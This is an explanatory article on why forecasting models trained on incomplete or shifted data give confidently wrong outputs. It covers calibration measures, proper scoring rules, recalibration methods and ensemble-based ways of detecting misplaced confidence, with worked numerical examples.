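# Confident wrong outputs from AI forecasting models trained on incomplete data, and how to detect them

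## What a confident forecast is and how confidence is measured

A forecasting model learns from past records to predict something not yet known, such as tomorrow's temperature or whether a patient will recover. Most models also give a probability or a range to show how certain the forecast is. A confident error is a forecast that gives a high probability to something that then does not happen, or a narrow range that does not contain the actual value.

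*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) tests language models on questions about recent events. One question was whether the Bank of Korea would hold its base rate at 2.50% or change it on July 16, 2026. Models without search extrapolated from a long series of holds and gave another hold a probability of 0.60 to 0.83, but the bank raised the rate. With search, the same models found a split vote on the bank's committee, guidance from its governor and accelerating inflation, and none of them gave a hold a probability above 0.30. The models could therefore handle the question when they had recent evidence, but the probabilities they gave without search did not show that this evidence was missing.

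One miss is weak evidence of misplaced confidence, because a forecaster who correctly gives an event a probability of 0.83 will still miss about one time in six. Telling misplaced confidence from bad luck requires many forecasts and a way to score them.

### Ways of stating confidence

A forecast of a yes-or-no event is usually given as a probability. A forecast of a quantity can take more forms, including quantiles. A quantile is a level that the outcome should stay under with a stated probability. If the 0.9 quantile of tomorrow's electricity demand is 40 gigawatts, demand should stay below 40 gigawatts on nine such days in ten. Two quantiles make a prediction interval, so the 0.05 and 0.95 quantiles bound a 90% interval. Weather services mostly use ensembles. They run a model many times from slightly different starting points, or run several models, and estimate the uncertainty from how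 much the results differ. If 20 of 50 runs produce rain, the forecast probability of rain is 0.4.

Each of these gives part of the cumulative distribution function $F(x)$, the probability that the outcome will be at most $x$. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) sorts general-purpose time series models by how they produce this function. Some output the parameters of a probability curve, some assign probabilities to bins of values, some output a fixed list of quantiles, and others generate sample paths that the user counts to estimate probabilities. The method matters most in the tails. For example, a model that outputs only the quantiles from 0.1 to 0.9 does not specify how probability is distributed below the 0.1 quantile or above the 0.9 quantile.

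Forecasters mostly set the width of an interval by assuming that errors follow a bell curve, estimating its variance and going two standard deviations either way, according to *Unimaginative Uncertainty* (Recht, 2026), a post from a graduate seminar on forecasting. Others simulate many futures, or take quantiles of the model's past errors, as conformal methods do. Recht objects that the "probability" in all these intervals depends on a chain of modelling decisions that nobody can verify, and that no second error bar covers doubt about the modelling itself. This objection seems right when the forecast is made. It is somewhat weaker once the outcomes are known, because anyone can then count how many fell inside the intervals, however they were built, although the count only covers conditions that have occurred.

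A single-number forecast, such as "31 degrees in London on Tuesday", does not include a confidence level, but it is easy to read as a promise. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) explains that AI weather models trained to minimise squared error estimate the conditional mean, which is the average over everything that could happen given the inputs. If the possible outcomes are one scorching afternoon and several hot ones, their average is a hot afternoon, so the forecast does not show the extreme even when the model has given it some weight.

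An ensemble at least indicates uncertainty through the spread of its members' forecasts, though that spread can be too small. In the same study, the members of the European weather centre's physics-based ensemble converged on too low a temperature for London as July 19, 2022 approached. Both 36 and 12 hours ahead, every member forecast a lower temperature than London reached.

### How data can be incomplete

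Forecasters can be short of data in several ways, and one model can suffer from more than one of them.

- The training data may lack the conditions that the model now meets. A weather model trained on the years 1979 to 2017 has seen no local heat beyond the records of those years.
- A variable that drives the outcome may be absent from the records. Doctors at a bedside notice things that nobody enters into a database.
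- Outcomes may be missing, or may exist only for cases that an earlier decision let through. A bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.
- Inputs that the model relies on may be absent when the forecast is due, because a sensor has failed or a laboratory result has not come back.
- Training stops at some date. A language model without search knows nothing of what came later, which was the trouble with the Korean forecasts.

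Selectively recorded outcomes, or "selective labels", are probably the hardest of these to notice, since the data set can look complete. In a medical example from *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026), the label is a final diagnosis, which exists only for patients whom somebody decided to test. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that a lender who tests a model on past loans measures its error only among people who received loans, and the result may not hold for everybody else. Which outcomes are missing can also depend on the outcome being predicted. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) studies forecasts of neurological recovery, where treatment decisions determine which patients keep an observable outcome. Those decisions rest on the same kind of prognosis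 that the model is supposed to supply, and perhaps on bedside factors that nobody measured. A test set drawn from patients with observable outcomes cannot show how the model does on the others.

### Three kinds of shift

Data can also be complete for the world they came from and wrong for the present one. Distribution shift is the general name for any difference between the data a model learned from and the data it now meets. Write $X$ for the inputs and $Y$ for the outcome. The joint distribution factors as

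$$P(X,Y) = P(Y \mid X)\,P(X) = P(X \mid Y)\,P(Y),$$

and *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) classifies shifts by which factor moves.

In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, $P(X)$, changes, but the probability of each outcome given the input, $P(Y \mid X)$, stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night.

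In a label shift, $P(Y)$ changes while $P(X \mid Y)$ stays the same. During an influenza wave, a larger share of the people in a waiting room have influenza, but influenza causes the same symptoms as before. A model trained on data from a quiet month will underestimate the probability of influenza during the wave.

In a concept shift (many papers say "concept drift"), $P(Y \mid X)$ changes. During a lockdown, electricity demand on a cold Tuesday in March differs from demand on every earlier such day, and a model whose only inputs are temperature and the calendar cannot distinguish them. This is perhaps the hardest shift to adapt to, since $P(Y \mid X)$ is what a forecasting model is meant to estimate. The example also shows that shift and missing variables are hard to separate. If the data had a column for "lockdown", the same event would count as a covariate shift, because an input would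 have taken a value outside the training range.

### Calibration, sharpness and discrimination

A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities agree with how often the events happen. Of all the days on which it gives rain a probability of 0.3, about 30% should turn out wet. For a yes-or-no event $Y$ and a stated probability $p$, the condition is

$$P(Y = 1 \mid \text{stated probability} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p.$$

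Sharpness is how concentrated forecasts are, as when intervals are narrow or probabilities are near 0 or 1. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes calibration as a joint property of forecasts and outcomes, and sharpness as a property of the forecasts alone. A forecast can therefore be sharp whether or not it turns out to be accurate.

Calibration alone is also easy to achieve. *Probabilistic Recalibration of Forecasts* (2019) compares a forecaster who always issues the long-term climate average with an ideal weather model that fully uses today's observations. Both can be equally well calibrated, but the weather model is far sharper, only because it uses more information. Forecasters therefore aim for the sharpest forecast that is still calibrated. Confident errors often arise when a model no longer has the information it had in training but still makes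 forecasts as sharp as that information justified.

Discrimination is how well the model ranks cases that will have the event above cases that will not. It is usually measured by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a random case with the event received a higher predicted probability than a random case without it. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the predicted probabilities, not their size. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, illustrate this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. If all its probabilities were divided by 100, no patient would ever qualify for advanced surgery, but the AUROC would stay the same.

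The real ADNEX model also shows a milder version of this. On 894 women whom hospitals recruited after the model was developed, it ranked tumours very well, with an AUROC of 0.91, but underestimated the risk. The women had 434 malignant tumours, 23% more than the sum of the model's probabilities.

*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) reports a much worse mismatch. A language model estimated its probability of proving each of 87 mathematical conjectures. Its estimates averaged 0.617, which implies about 54 proofs, but it produced 9. The AUROC was still 0.714. The model succeeded on about 5% of the problems to which it assigned a probability of 0.50 to 0.59, and on 37.5% of those to which it assigned 0.80 to 0.89. The estimates could therefore help someone choose which problems to try first, but not predict how many proofs to expect. Nine successes is a small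 sample for judging the ranking, but it is enough to show overconfidence, since the 95% interval for the success rate is 5.5% to 18.5%, well below the average estimate of 61.7%.

### Scores that reward honest probabilities

Counting right and wrong answers does not reveal overconfidence. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) gives the example of an event with a true probability of 0.6, for which Alice forecasts 0.6 and Bob forecasts 1. Bob is overconfident, but both are predicting "yes", so both are right 60% of the time.

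The Brier score separates them. For $n$ forecasts $p_i$ of events with outcomes $y_i$ (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), it is the mean squared error of the probabilities:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2.$$

Lower scores are better. Alice's expected score is $0.6 \times 0.4^2 + 0.4 \times 0.6^2 = 0.24$, and Bob's is $0.4 \times 1^2 = 0.40$. A forecaster who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25, a common baseline. The model that overrated its own proofs scored 0.351, which is worse than if it had answered 0.5 every time.

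The Brier score has the property that statisticians call proper. Let $S(P, Q)$ be the expected penalty for stating the distribution $P$ when the truth is $Q$. A score is proper if

$$S(Q, Q) \le S(P, Q) \quad \text{for every } P \text{ and } Q,$$

so that no one can expect to gain by stating anything other than the true probabilities. It is strictly proper if the truth is the only optimum. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the idea to Brier's search in 1950 for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not play. The logarithmic score, $-\log$ of the probability given to what happened, is strictly proper as well and much harsher on confident errors. Bob's penalty, on the 40% of occasions when the event fails to happen, is infinite.

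Waghmare and Ziegel note that different proper scores can rank two imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data. Brier scores also can't be compared across problems with different base rates. For an event that happens once in a hundred cases, a forecaster who always gives a probability of 0.01 gets a Brier score of about 0.01 without knowing anything about any individual case.

For quantities the standard tool is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. If $F$ is the forecast's cumulative distribution function and $y$ the outcome, then

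$$\text{CRPS}(F, y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(F(x) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le x\}\big)^2\,dx,$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{y \le x\}$ is 1 if the outcome is at most $x$ and 0 otherwise. For each threshold $x$ the integrand is just the Brier score of the event "the outcome is at most $x$", and the integral adds these up over all thresholds. An equivalent form is easier to compute for an ensemble:

$$\text{CRPS}(F, y) = \mathbb{E}|X - y| - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}|X - X'|,$$

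with $X$ and $X'$ two independent draws from the forecast. The first term charges for distance from the outcome and the second gives credit for spread.

Suppose three forecasts of a temperature all centre on 22 degrees: a single number, 22; a narrow ensemble of 20, 22 and 24; and a wide ensemble of 16, 22 and 28. If the outcome is 22, their CRPS values are 0, 0.44 and 1.33, and the single number scores best because lower is better. If the outcome is 27, the values are 5, 4.11 and 3, and the wide ensemble scores best. The CRPS in effect treats a single-number forecast as a claim of complete certainty, and *ScoringBench* (2026) notes that the score for such a forecast reduces to the absolute error, $|y - \hat{y}|$.

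### Checking calibration against a record

The basic way to show calibration is a reliability diagram, which groups forecasts into bins by stated probability and plots each bin's observed event frequency against its average stated probability. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, while an overconfident model's points lie below it at high probabilities and above it at low ones.

The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. With $n$ forecasts in $M$ bins, of which bin $m$ holds $n_m$,

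$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_m}{n}\,\big|\bar{y}_m - \bar{p}_m\big|,$$

where $\bar{p}_m$ is the average stated probability in the bin and $\bar{y}_m$ the share of events. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, made the measure popular for image classifiers, where $p$ is the confidence in the predicted class and $y$ records whether the class was right. The arithmetic is the same for event forecasts.

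ECE has two weaknesses. It is not strictly proper, since a forecaster who always states the base rate gets a perfect 0, and it depends on the choice of bins. In *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2021) drew the diagram for 92 rain forecasts at Niamey, Niger, with 9, 10 and 11 equal bins and got three drastically different pictures. They propose letting an algorithm choose the bins, with the constraint that the observed frequency never falls as the stated probability rises.

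Medical statisticians tend to prefer measures without bins. The ratio of observed to expected events compares the number of events with the sum of the probabilities; for ADNEX it was 1.23. The calibration intercept and slope come from a logistic regression of the outcome on the log-odds of the stated probability:

$$\operatorname{logit} P(Y = 1) = a + b \operatorname{logit}(p), \qquad \operatorname{logit}(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

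The intercept is the estimate of $a$ when $b$ is fixed at 1. A negative intercept means that the probabilities are too high on average, and a positive one means that they are too low. The slope is the estimate of $b$ when $a$ and $b$ are estimated together. A slope below 1 indicates overconfidence, with probabilities too close to 0 and 1. ADNEX had an intercept of 0.81 and a slope of 0.93, so its probabilities were too low on average, but their spread was about right.

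A calibration diagram shows an average, so it doesn't guarantee that a model is calibrated in each case. A model can be overconfident in one season and underconfident in another, and the two errors can cancel in the diagram. Van Calster and colleagues use the term "strong calibration" for a model whose probabilities match observed frequencies at every combination of inputs, and they consider it unachievable in practice.

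The simplest check for intervals is coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside them. A 90% interval should cover about 90% of outcomes. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* tested Sundial, a general-purpose time series model, and found that its 80% intervals covered only 40% of outcomes. Coverage is informative only alongside the interval's width, because a wide enough interval covers every outcome.

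A fuller check uses the probability integral transform (PIT), the value $F(y)$, which measures how far up the forecast distribution the outcome landed. *Forecasting* (2020) states that if the model is calibrated, these values spread evenly between 0 and 1, so their histogram is flat. For an ensemble, the counterpart is the rank histogram, which records how many members the outcome exceeded. With 50 members there are 51 possible positions, and the outcome should exceed every member only about 2% of the time. *Machine learning methods for postprocessing ensemble forecasts of wind gusts* (2021) interprets a U-shaped histogram as a sign of too little spread, because too many outcomes land at or beyond the edges of the forecast range, and a hump-shaped one as a sign of too much. A pile at one end indicates only that the forecasts lean to one side.

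### A worked example

Suppose a model has issued 1,000 event forecasts and, for simplicity, only ever says 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9. The counts are invented.

| Stated probability | Forecasts | Events | Observed frequency | Gap | Share of ECE | Squared errors, summed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 500 | 60 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.010 | 53.0 |
| 0.5 | 300 | 135 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.015 | 75.0 |
| 0.9 | 200 | 130 | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.050 | 58.0 |
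| All | 1,000 | 325 | 0.325 | | 0.075 | 186.0 |

Each entry under "Share of ECE" is the gap times the bin's share of the forecasts. For the top bin, this is $0.25 \times 200/1000 = 0.05$. The ECE is the sum of these entries, 0.075. The last column gives the sum of the squared errors in each bin. In the top bin, the 130 events contribute $(0.9 - 1)^2 = 0.01$ each and the 70 non-events contribute $(0.9 - 0)^2 = 0.81$ each, for a total of 58. The column sums to 186, and dividing by the 1,000 forecasts gives a Brier score of 0.186.

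The problem is almost entirely in the top bin, where the model missed 70 times and a calibrated model would have missed 20 times, even though the overall ECE of 0.075 looks tolerable. Those 70 forecasts are 7% of the record and account for 30% of the total Brier penalty. The calibration intercept of −0.41 and slope of 0.61 are consistent with this, since they indicate forecasts that are too high on average and too extreme. Discrimination is decent, with an AUROC of 0.76.

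Dimitriadis and colleagues split the Brier score into parts that measure the difficulty of the problem, the model's discrimination and its miscalibration. Always stating the base rate of 0.325 would score 0.2194, which measures the difficulty. Replacing each stated probability with its bin's observed frequency would score 0.1726. The difference, 0.0468, measures discrimination. The model's actual score of 0.186 is about 0.0135 higher than 0.1726, and that gap measures miscalibration. The model comfortably beats the base rate, but its average score barely reflects that its most confident forecasts fail more than a third of the time.

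### Recalibration

If the ranking is good and the probabilities are off, one can leave the model alone and correct its output, using outcomes it did not train on. Temperature scaling does this with a single number. It divides the model's log-odds (for several classes, its raw scores) by a temperature $T$. For a yes-or-no event the new probability is

$$q = \frac{p^{\beta}}{p^{\beta} + (1-p)^{\beta}}, \qquad \beta = \frac{1}{T}.$$

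A temperature above 1 pulls every probability towards 0.5, and one below 1 pushes them outwards. The fit picks the temperature with the best average logarithmic score on the held-out outcomes. In one test by Guo and colleagues, temperature scaling cut the ECE of a 110-layer image classifier from 16.5% to 1.3%. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) explains that temperature scaling never changes which class gets the highest probability. It also explains that if the held-out set is so small that the model makes no mistakes on it, the best fit makes the model as confident as possible. Ruling out temperatures below 1 avoids this.

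Temperature scaling has only one parameter, however, so it cannot correct every pattern of miscalibration. Fitted to the table above, it gives $\beta = 0.67$, which lowers 0.9 to 0.81, raises 0.1 to 0.19 and leaves 0.5 unchanged. The Brier score improves slightly, to 0.181, but the ECE worsens to 0.081 because the low forecasts were already nearly right. Platt scaling, which fits a shift as well as a scale factor, changes 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 to 0.14, 0.38 and 0.70 and reduces the ECE to 0.04.

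Isotonic regression assumes no formula and fits the step function that best matches the outcomes without ever falling as the score rises. *Calibration of medical diagnostic classifier scores to the probability of disease* describes the usual algorithm. It sorts the cases by score and gives each one its own outcome, 0 or 1, as its starting probability. Wherever a case or group of cases has a higher probability than the next one up, the algorithm merges the two and gives both their average. It repeats this until the probabilities never fall. Applied to the table, it returns 0.12, 0.45 and 0.65. Because it is more flexible, isotonic regression needs more data than Platt scaling, according to *Calibrated, cost-sensitive, explainable ensemble learning for customer churn prediction in retail banking*. On the 110-layer classifier, its ECE was 5.0%, worse than that of temperature scaling. Neither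 method can correct the ranking of a badly ranked case. Both also assume, as Guo and colleagues state, that the held-out outcomes come from the same distribution as future cases. A temperature fitted on years in which the Bank of Korea kept holding its rate would probably have made the July forecast more confident.

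## Theory: how gaps in the data become misplaced confidence

Held-out outcomes usually have the same gaps as the training data, so a model can pass calibration checks and still be far too confident about cases the records left out. This can happen in several ways, most of which can be shown with a calculation simple enough to do by hand.

### Extrapolation

A simple logistic model turns an input $x$ into a probability with

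$$p(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-wx}}.$$

Suppose the weight $w$ is 2 and all the training inputs lie between −1 and 1. At $x = 1$, the edge of the data, the model gives a probability of 0.88, which its developer can compare with the outcomes of nearby cases. At $x = 5$, where there are no data, it gives 0.99995, or about one miss in 22,000 forecasts. This number comes entirely from the assumption that the log-odds keep rising along a straight line. If the true probability levelled off at 0.88 beyond $x = 1$, the training data would look the same.

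Neural networks are far more flexible inside the range of their data, but many of them behave like the logistic model outside it. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved this for classifiers that use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions and computes a linear function, plus a constant, in each. Anyone who moves outwards from the origin in a straight line eventually enters a region that the line never leaves. From there on, the network's raw score for class $k$ at the input $\alpha x$ is $\alpha\, v_k \cdot x + a_k$, and the gap between two classes is

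$$f_k(\alpha x) - f_j(\alpha x) = \alpha\,(v_k - v_j)\cdot x + (a_k - a_j).$$

As $\alpha$ grows, so does the gap, and the probability of the leading class approaches 1.

The theorem requires $v_k$ and $v_j$ to differ for every pair of classes in every region, and it then holds for almost every direction $x$. Hein and colleagues call this condition very weak, and a normally trained network would probably satisfy it. The requirement that inputs can grow without limit is more restrictive. Pixel values are bounded, so the theorem does not directly apply to images. Prices and rainfall totals have no fixed ceiling, but they remain finite, and the theorem does not give a distance at which confidence becomes excessive. It also does not cover networks that are not piecewise linear, such as the transformers used in language models.

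Hein and colleagues point out that temperature scaling does not solve the problem. In the logistic example, a temperature of 2 halves the log-odds and lowers the probability at $x = 5$ from 0.99995 to 0.993, but at $x = 10$ the probability is again 0.99995.

Other network designs avoid arbitrarily high confidence far from the training data. Hein and colleagues also prove that a radial basis function network, whose scores fade with distance from the training points, gives nearly equal probabilities to all classes when an input is far from all of those points. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that adding a suitable extra class to an ordinary network also prevents arbitrarily high confidence in the original classes.

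For forecasts of quantities, the same reasoning applies to the width of the prediction interval. If a ReLU network outputs the logarithm of the forecast variance, that output also becomes linear far from the data, so the interval will usually widen or shrink exponentially with distance, and the training data do little to determine which.

### A variable that never varied

A new input can also lie well inside the familiar range while something else has changed. Let

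$$y = x + 5z + \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is bell-shaped noise with a standard deviation of 1, and let $z$ be 0 throughout the training period. Here $z$ could be a lockdown or a new tariff. With plenty of data, a model learns that $y$ equals $x$ plus noise and gives a 90% interval of $x \pm 1.64$. This interval is exactly right as long as $z$ stays at 0. When $z$ becomes 1, outcomes centre on $x + 5$, and the interval contains only those for which the noise happens to fall below −3.36. That is about one outcome in 2,500.

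More data from the same period would not help, because they would only make the estimate of the relation between $x$ and $y$ more precise and the interval slightly narrower. Adding a column for $z$ would not help either, because $z$ would be zero in every row and any coefficient would fit equally well.

The result is different if $z$ did vary in training but nobody recorded it. Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*, analyse this case with the law of total variance:

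$$\operatorname{Var}(Y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(Y \mid x, z)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid x, z] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid x])^2\big],$$

with the outer averages taken over $z$ at the given $x$. To a model without $z$, the effect of $z$ looks like additional noise. The model's intervals widen to allow for it, but by the same amount on every day. The table applies this to the example, for a model that fits a bell curve of constant width, with $z$ independent of $x$.

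| Share of training days with $z = 1$ | 90% interval for $y - x$ | Coverage when $z = 0$ | Coverage when $z = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −1.64 to 1.64 | 90% | 0.04% |
| 10% | −2.47 to 3.47 | 99.3% | 6.2% |
| 50% | −1.93 to 6.93 | 97.3% | 97.3% |

The middle row is probably the most troubling for anyone who relies on coverage as a check. Over all days the interval covers 90.0% of outcomes, as intended, but it covers too many on ordinary days and almost none on the days that matter, those with $z = 1$. Gruber and colleagues note more generally that intervals can cover too much for some values of an unrecorded variable and too little for others. If the share of days with $z = 1$ later rose from 10% to 50%, overall coverage would fall to 53%, although neither the inputs nor the effect of $z$ had changed.

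Gruber and colleagues reject the view, held by some machine learning researchers, that uncertainty about a model's form can be safely ignored if the model is flexible enough to approximate any relation. They object that this assumes the data contain every relevant variable, measured without error. The example supports their objection, because a network of any size, given only $x$, would produce the first row of the table.

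### Outcomes that nobody recorded

Suppose a hospital wants to forecast a complication, and half of all complications never reach its records, whatever the patient's characteristics. The records then show these patients as having had no complication. Gruber and colleagues derive what a model learns from such labels:

$$P(\text{recorded} \mid x) = P(\text{event} \mid x) + P(\text{false record} \mid x) - P(\text{missed event} \mid x).$$

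For patients with a true risk of 60%, the model predicts a risk of $0.6 + 0 - 0.3 = 0.3$. This gives them a 70% chance of avoiding a complication that most of them will have. If the records missed 90% of complications, the predicted chance of avoiding one would be 94%.

Sample size does not affect this bias. With a million records of such patients, a 95% interval for the learned risk would run from 0.299 to 0.301. A reliability diagram would not reveal the bias either, because the held-out records also contain a complication for 30% of these patients. If the outcome data were complete, the ratio of observed to expected events would be 2.

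Someone who knew that half the events were missing could correct the probabilities by doubling them. But the records alone don't show how many events are missing, since a true risk of 60% with half the events missing produces the same records as a true risk of 30% with none missing. If recording differs between groups, the model also ranks cases by risk less accurately. Two patients with a true risk of 60% would get learned risks of 54% and 18% if one came from a clinic that records 90% of complications and the other from a clinic that records 30%.

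It matters what happens to the unrecorded cases. If the hospital leaves them out of the data instead of counting them as complication-free, the model learns from the 30% of patients with a recorded complication and the 40% who had none, and the risk comes out at $0.3/0.7$, or 43%. In general, Gruber and colleagues show, dropping incomplete cases multiplies the probability of each outcome by

$$\frac{P(\text{complete} \mid y, x)}{P(\text{complete} \mid x)}.$$

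This factor is 1 when, for given inputs, whether a record is complete does not depend on the outcome. Losing a random tenth of the files therefore makes the estimates less precise but does not bias them.

Some errors in the records reduce confidence. If staff enter the wrong outcome for a random 10% of patients, regardless of the true outcome, the model learns a risk of 86% for patients whose true risk is 95%. Misplaced confidence arises when the errors run mostly one way, as they do when staff are more likely to miss an event than to record one that didn't happen.

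### Training past the point of good calibration

A network can also become overconfident on data that resemble its training set just because its developers train it for longer. Most classifiers learn by minimising the logarithmic score on the training cases. Once a network classifies all of those cases correctly, it can still lower its score by making every probability more extreme, because there are no misclassified cases left to raise the score.

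A yes-or-no model could be right on every training case and on 73% of new ones, while giving the same confidence for every answer.

| Stated confidence | Average logarithmic score, training cases | Average logarithmic score, new cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0.73 | 0.315 | 0.583 |
| 0.95 | 0.051 | 0.846 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 1.251 |

Lower is better, so training pushes the model down the table while its forecasts of new cases get worse.

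Guo and colleagues observed this in 2017 while training a 110-layer network on images in 100 classes. Late in training, its logarithmic score on test images worsened while its test error fell from 29% to 27%. A developer who watched only the error rate would have continued training. Across networks, they found that calibration got worse with more layers, wider layers and less weight decay (a penalty on large weights), but they did not claim to have shown that these factors caused the change.

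The same pattern appears in models newer than those of 2017. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, found it in an image network, a vision transformer and Llama 3 8B, a language model that they fine-tuned on multiple-choice science questions. In each, the expected calibration error reached its minimum early in training and then rose, while accuracy improved only marginally. The image network was best calibrated at around epoch 60 of 200. By the end, it was almost as confident about the cases it had been uncertain about at epoch 60 as about the rest. These are all classification tasks, so they are limited evidence about forecasting, but training a forecasting model on the same score rewards confidence in the same way.

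This is the easiest of the problems to repair, because held-out outcomes from the same source reveal it. Temperature scaling removes much of the excess confidence, but it doesn't make a model safe to use on data from other sources. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reports that after temperature scaling, calibration error still rose under distribution shift in every model tested. Without the scaling, some underconfident models appeared to become better calibrated under shift, because their underconfidence offset a general tendency towards overconfidence on unfamiliar images.

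### Underspecification

When a column for $z$ contains only zeros, coefficients of 0 and 5 fit the training data equally well and score equally well on held-out data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) uses the term underspecification for cases like this, where a training procedure could return many different models with about the same held-out performance. Arbitrary details such as the random starting weights then determine which model it returns.

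Their simplest example is an epidemic forecast. In the standard model, infected people $I$ in a population of $N$ infect the susceptible people $S$ at a rate $\beta$ and stay infectious for $D$ days on average:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \beta\,\frac{I}{N}\,S - \frac{I}{D}.$$

Early on, almost everyone is susceptible, so $S \approx N$ and infections grow exponentially at the rate $\beta - 1/D$. Early case counts determine only this difference. Suppose it is 0.2 per day, so that infections double every three and a half days. An infectious period of 10 days with $\beta = 0.3$ fits, and so does a period of 1 day with $\beta = 1.2$. The share of the population infected at the peak is

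$$1 - \frac{1 + \ln R}{R}, \qquad R = \beta D,$$

which is 30% for the long infectious period and 1.5% for the short one. In a city of a million, one fit forecasts 300,000 simultaneous infections and the other 15,000. An interval based on how closely the curve follows the early counts would be narrow around either.

D'Amour and colleagues generated their data from this model, so its form was correct and the only difficulty was the missing later data. The forecast depended on the fitting procedure's starting value of $D$. Epidemiologists address this with outside evidence, such as studies of how long patients stay infectious.

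Large networks behave similarly. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten models to detect diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, varying only the random starting weights of the last training stage. The calibration curves of two of these models nearly matched for each of the four camera types in the training data but differed markedly for a fifth that the models had not seen. Only 287 photographs came from the fifth camera, so some of the variation between the ten models could be chance, though a statistical test on their discrimination suggests that not all of it is ($p = 0.007$). The same group trained 50 image classifiers with different random seeds. Their accuracy averaged 75.9% on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated images, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points.

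A developer who picks the model with the best test score or calibration curve may in effect be picking at random among models that will behave differently in use.

### Noise and missing knowledge

Differences between equally good models give a way to measure epistemic uncertainty, the part of a forecast's uncertainty that comes from not knowing the true relation between inputs and outcomes. Researchers commonly distinguish it from aleatoric uncertainty, or noise, which is the variation in outcomes that would remain even if we knew that relation. More observations reduce epistemic uncertainty but not the noise. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) introduces both kinds.

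The line between noise and missing knowledge depends on what the data contain. As Gruber and colleagues point out, a die roll is pure noise to a gambler but would be predictable to someone who had measured the throw exactly. In the example with $z = 1$ on a tenth of days, the apparent noise has a standard deviation of 1.80 for a model without $z$, but only 1 for a model with it. The excess came from missing knowledge, which could have been reduced only by adding a new column to the data, not by adding more rows.

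An ensemble of models shows the distinction fairly directly. Suppose four models forecast whether a river will flood. Their average probability is 0.5 if each gives 0.5, but it is also 0.5 if two give 0.99 and two give 0.01, even though the models then disagree. *JUCAL* (2026) compares the first case to several doctors who all say they are too uncertain to make a diagnosis. The second case resembles doctors who are each sure of a different diagnosis.

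Entropy is the usual way to separate noise from epistemic uncertainty. For a yes-or-no forecast, it is 1 bit at a probability of 0.5 and 0 at certainty. If four models' forecasts average 0.5, the averaged forecast has an entropy of 1 bit whether the models agree or split. When all four give 0.5, their own entropies also average 1 bit, so all the uncertainty counts as noise. When they split between confident yes and confident no, each has an entropy of only 0.08 bits, and the remaining 0.92 bits count as epistemic.

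For a quantity, each of $M$ models gives a mean $\mu_m$ and a variance $\sigma_m^2$, and the total variance is

$$\sigma^2 = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma_m^2}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(\mu_m - \mu)^2}_{\text{disagreement}},$$

where $\mu$ is the average of the means.

### What ensemble disagreement can reveal

The most common method, the deep ensemble, trains the same network several times on the same data from different random starting weights. The trained networks should make similar predictions where the data determine the answer, but their predictions may differ where the data leave the answer underspecified. The method uses those differences as a sign of uncertainty.

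D'Amour and colleagues found that pairs of their image classifiers gave different labels to 24.5% of ordinary photographs and to 50.9% of photographs showing the same classes of object in unusual settings. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review, calls deep ensembles the de facto gold standard and reports that they were better calibrated and detected unfamiliar inputs better than approximate Bayesian methods in several independent benchmarks. It adds that the advantage narrows once the individual models in an ensemble are well calibrated.

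Disagreement among an ensemble's members is informative, but its absence is much harder to interpret because the members can share an error. The forecast of member $m$ is the true value plus $b + e_m$, where $b$ is the error that all members share and $e_m$ is the member's own. The spread of the ensemble depends only on the $e_m$. Averaging the forecasts reduces the effect of the $e_m$, so the error in a large ensemble's forecast is mostly $b$, about which the spread contains no information.

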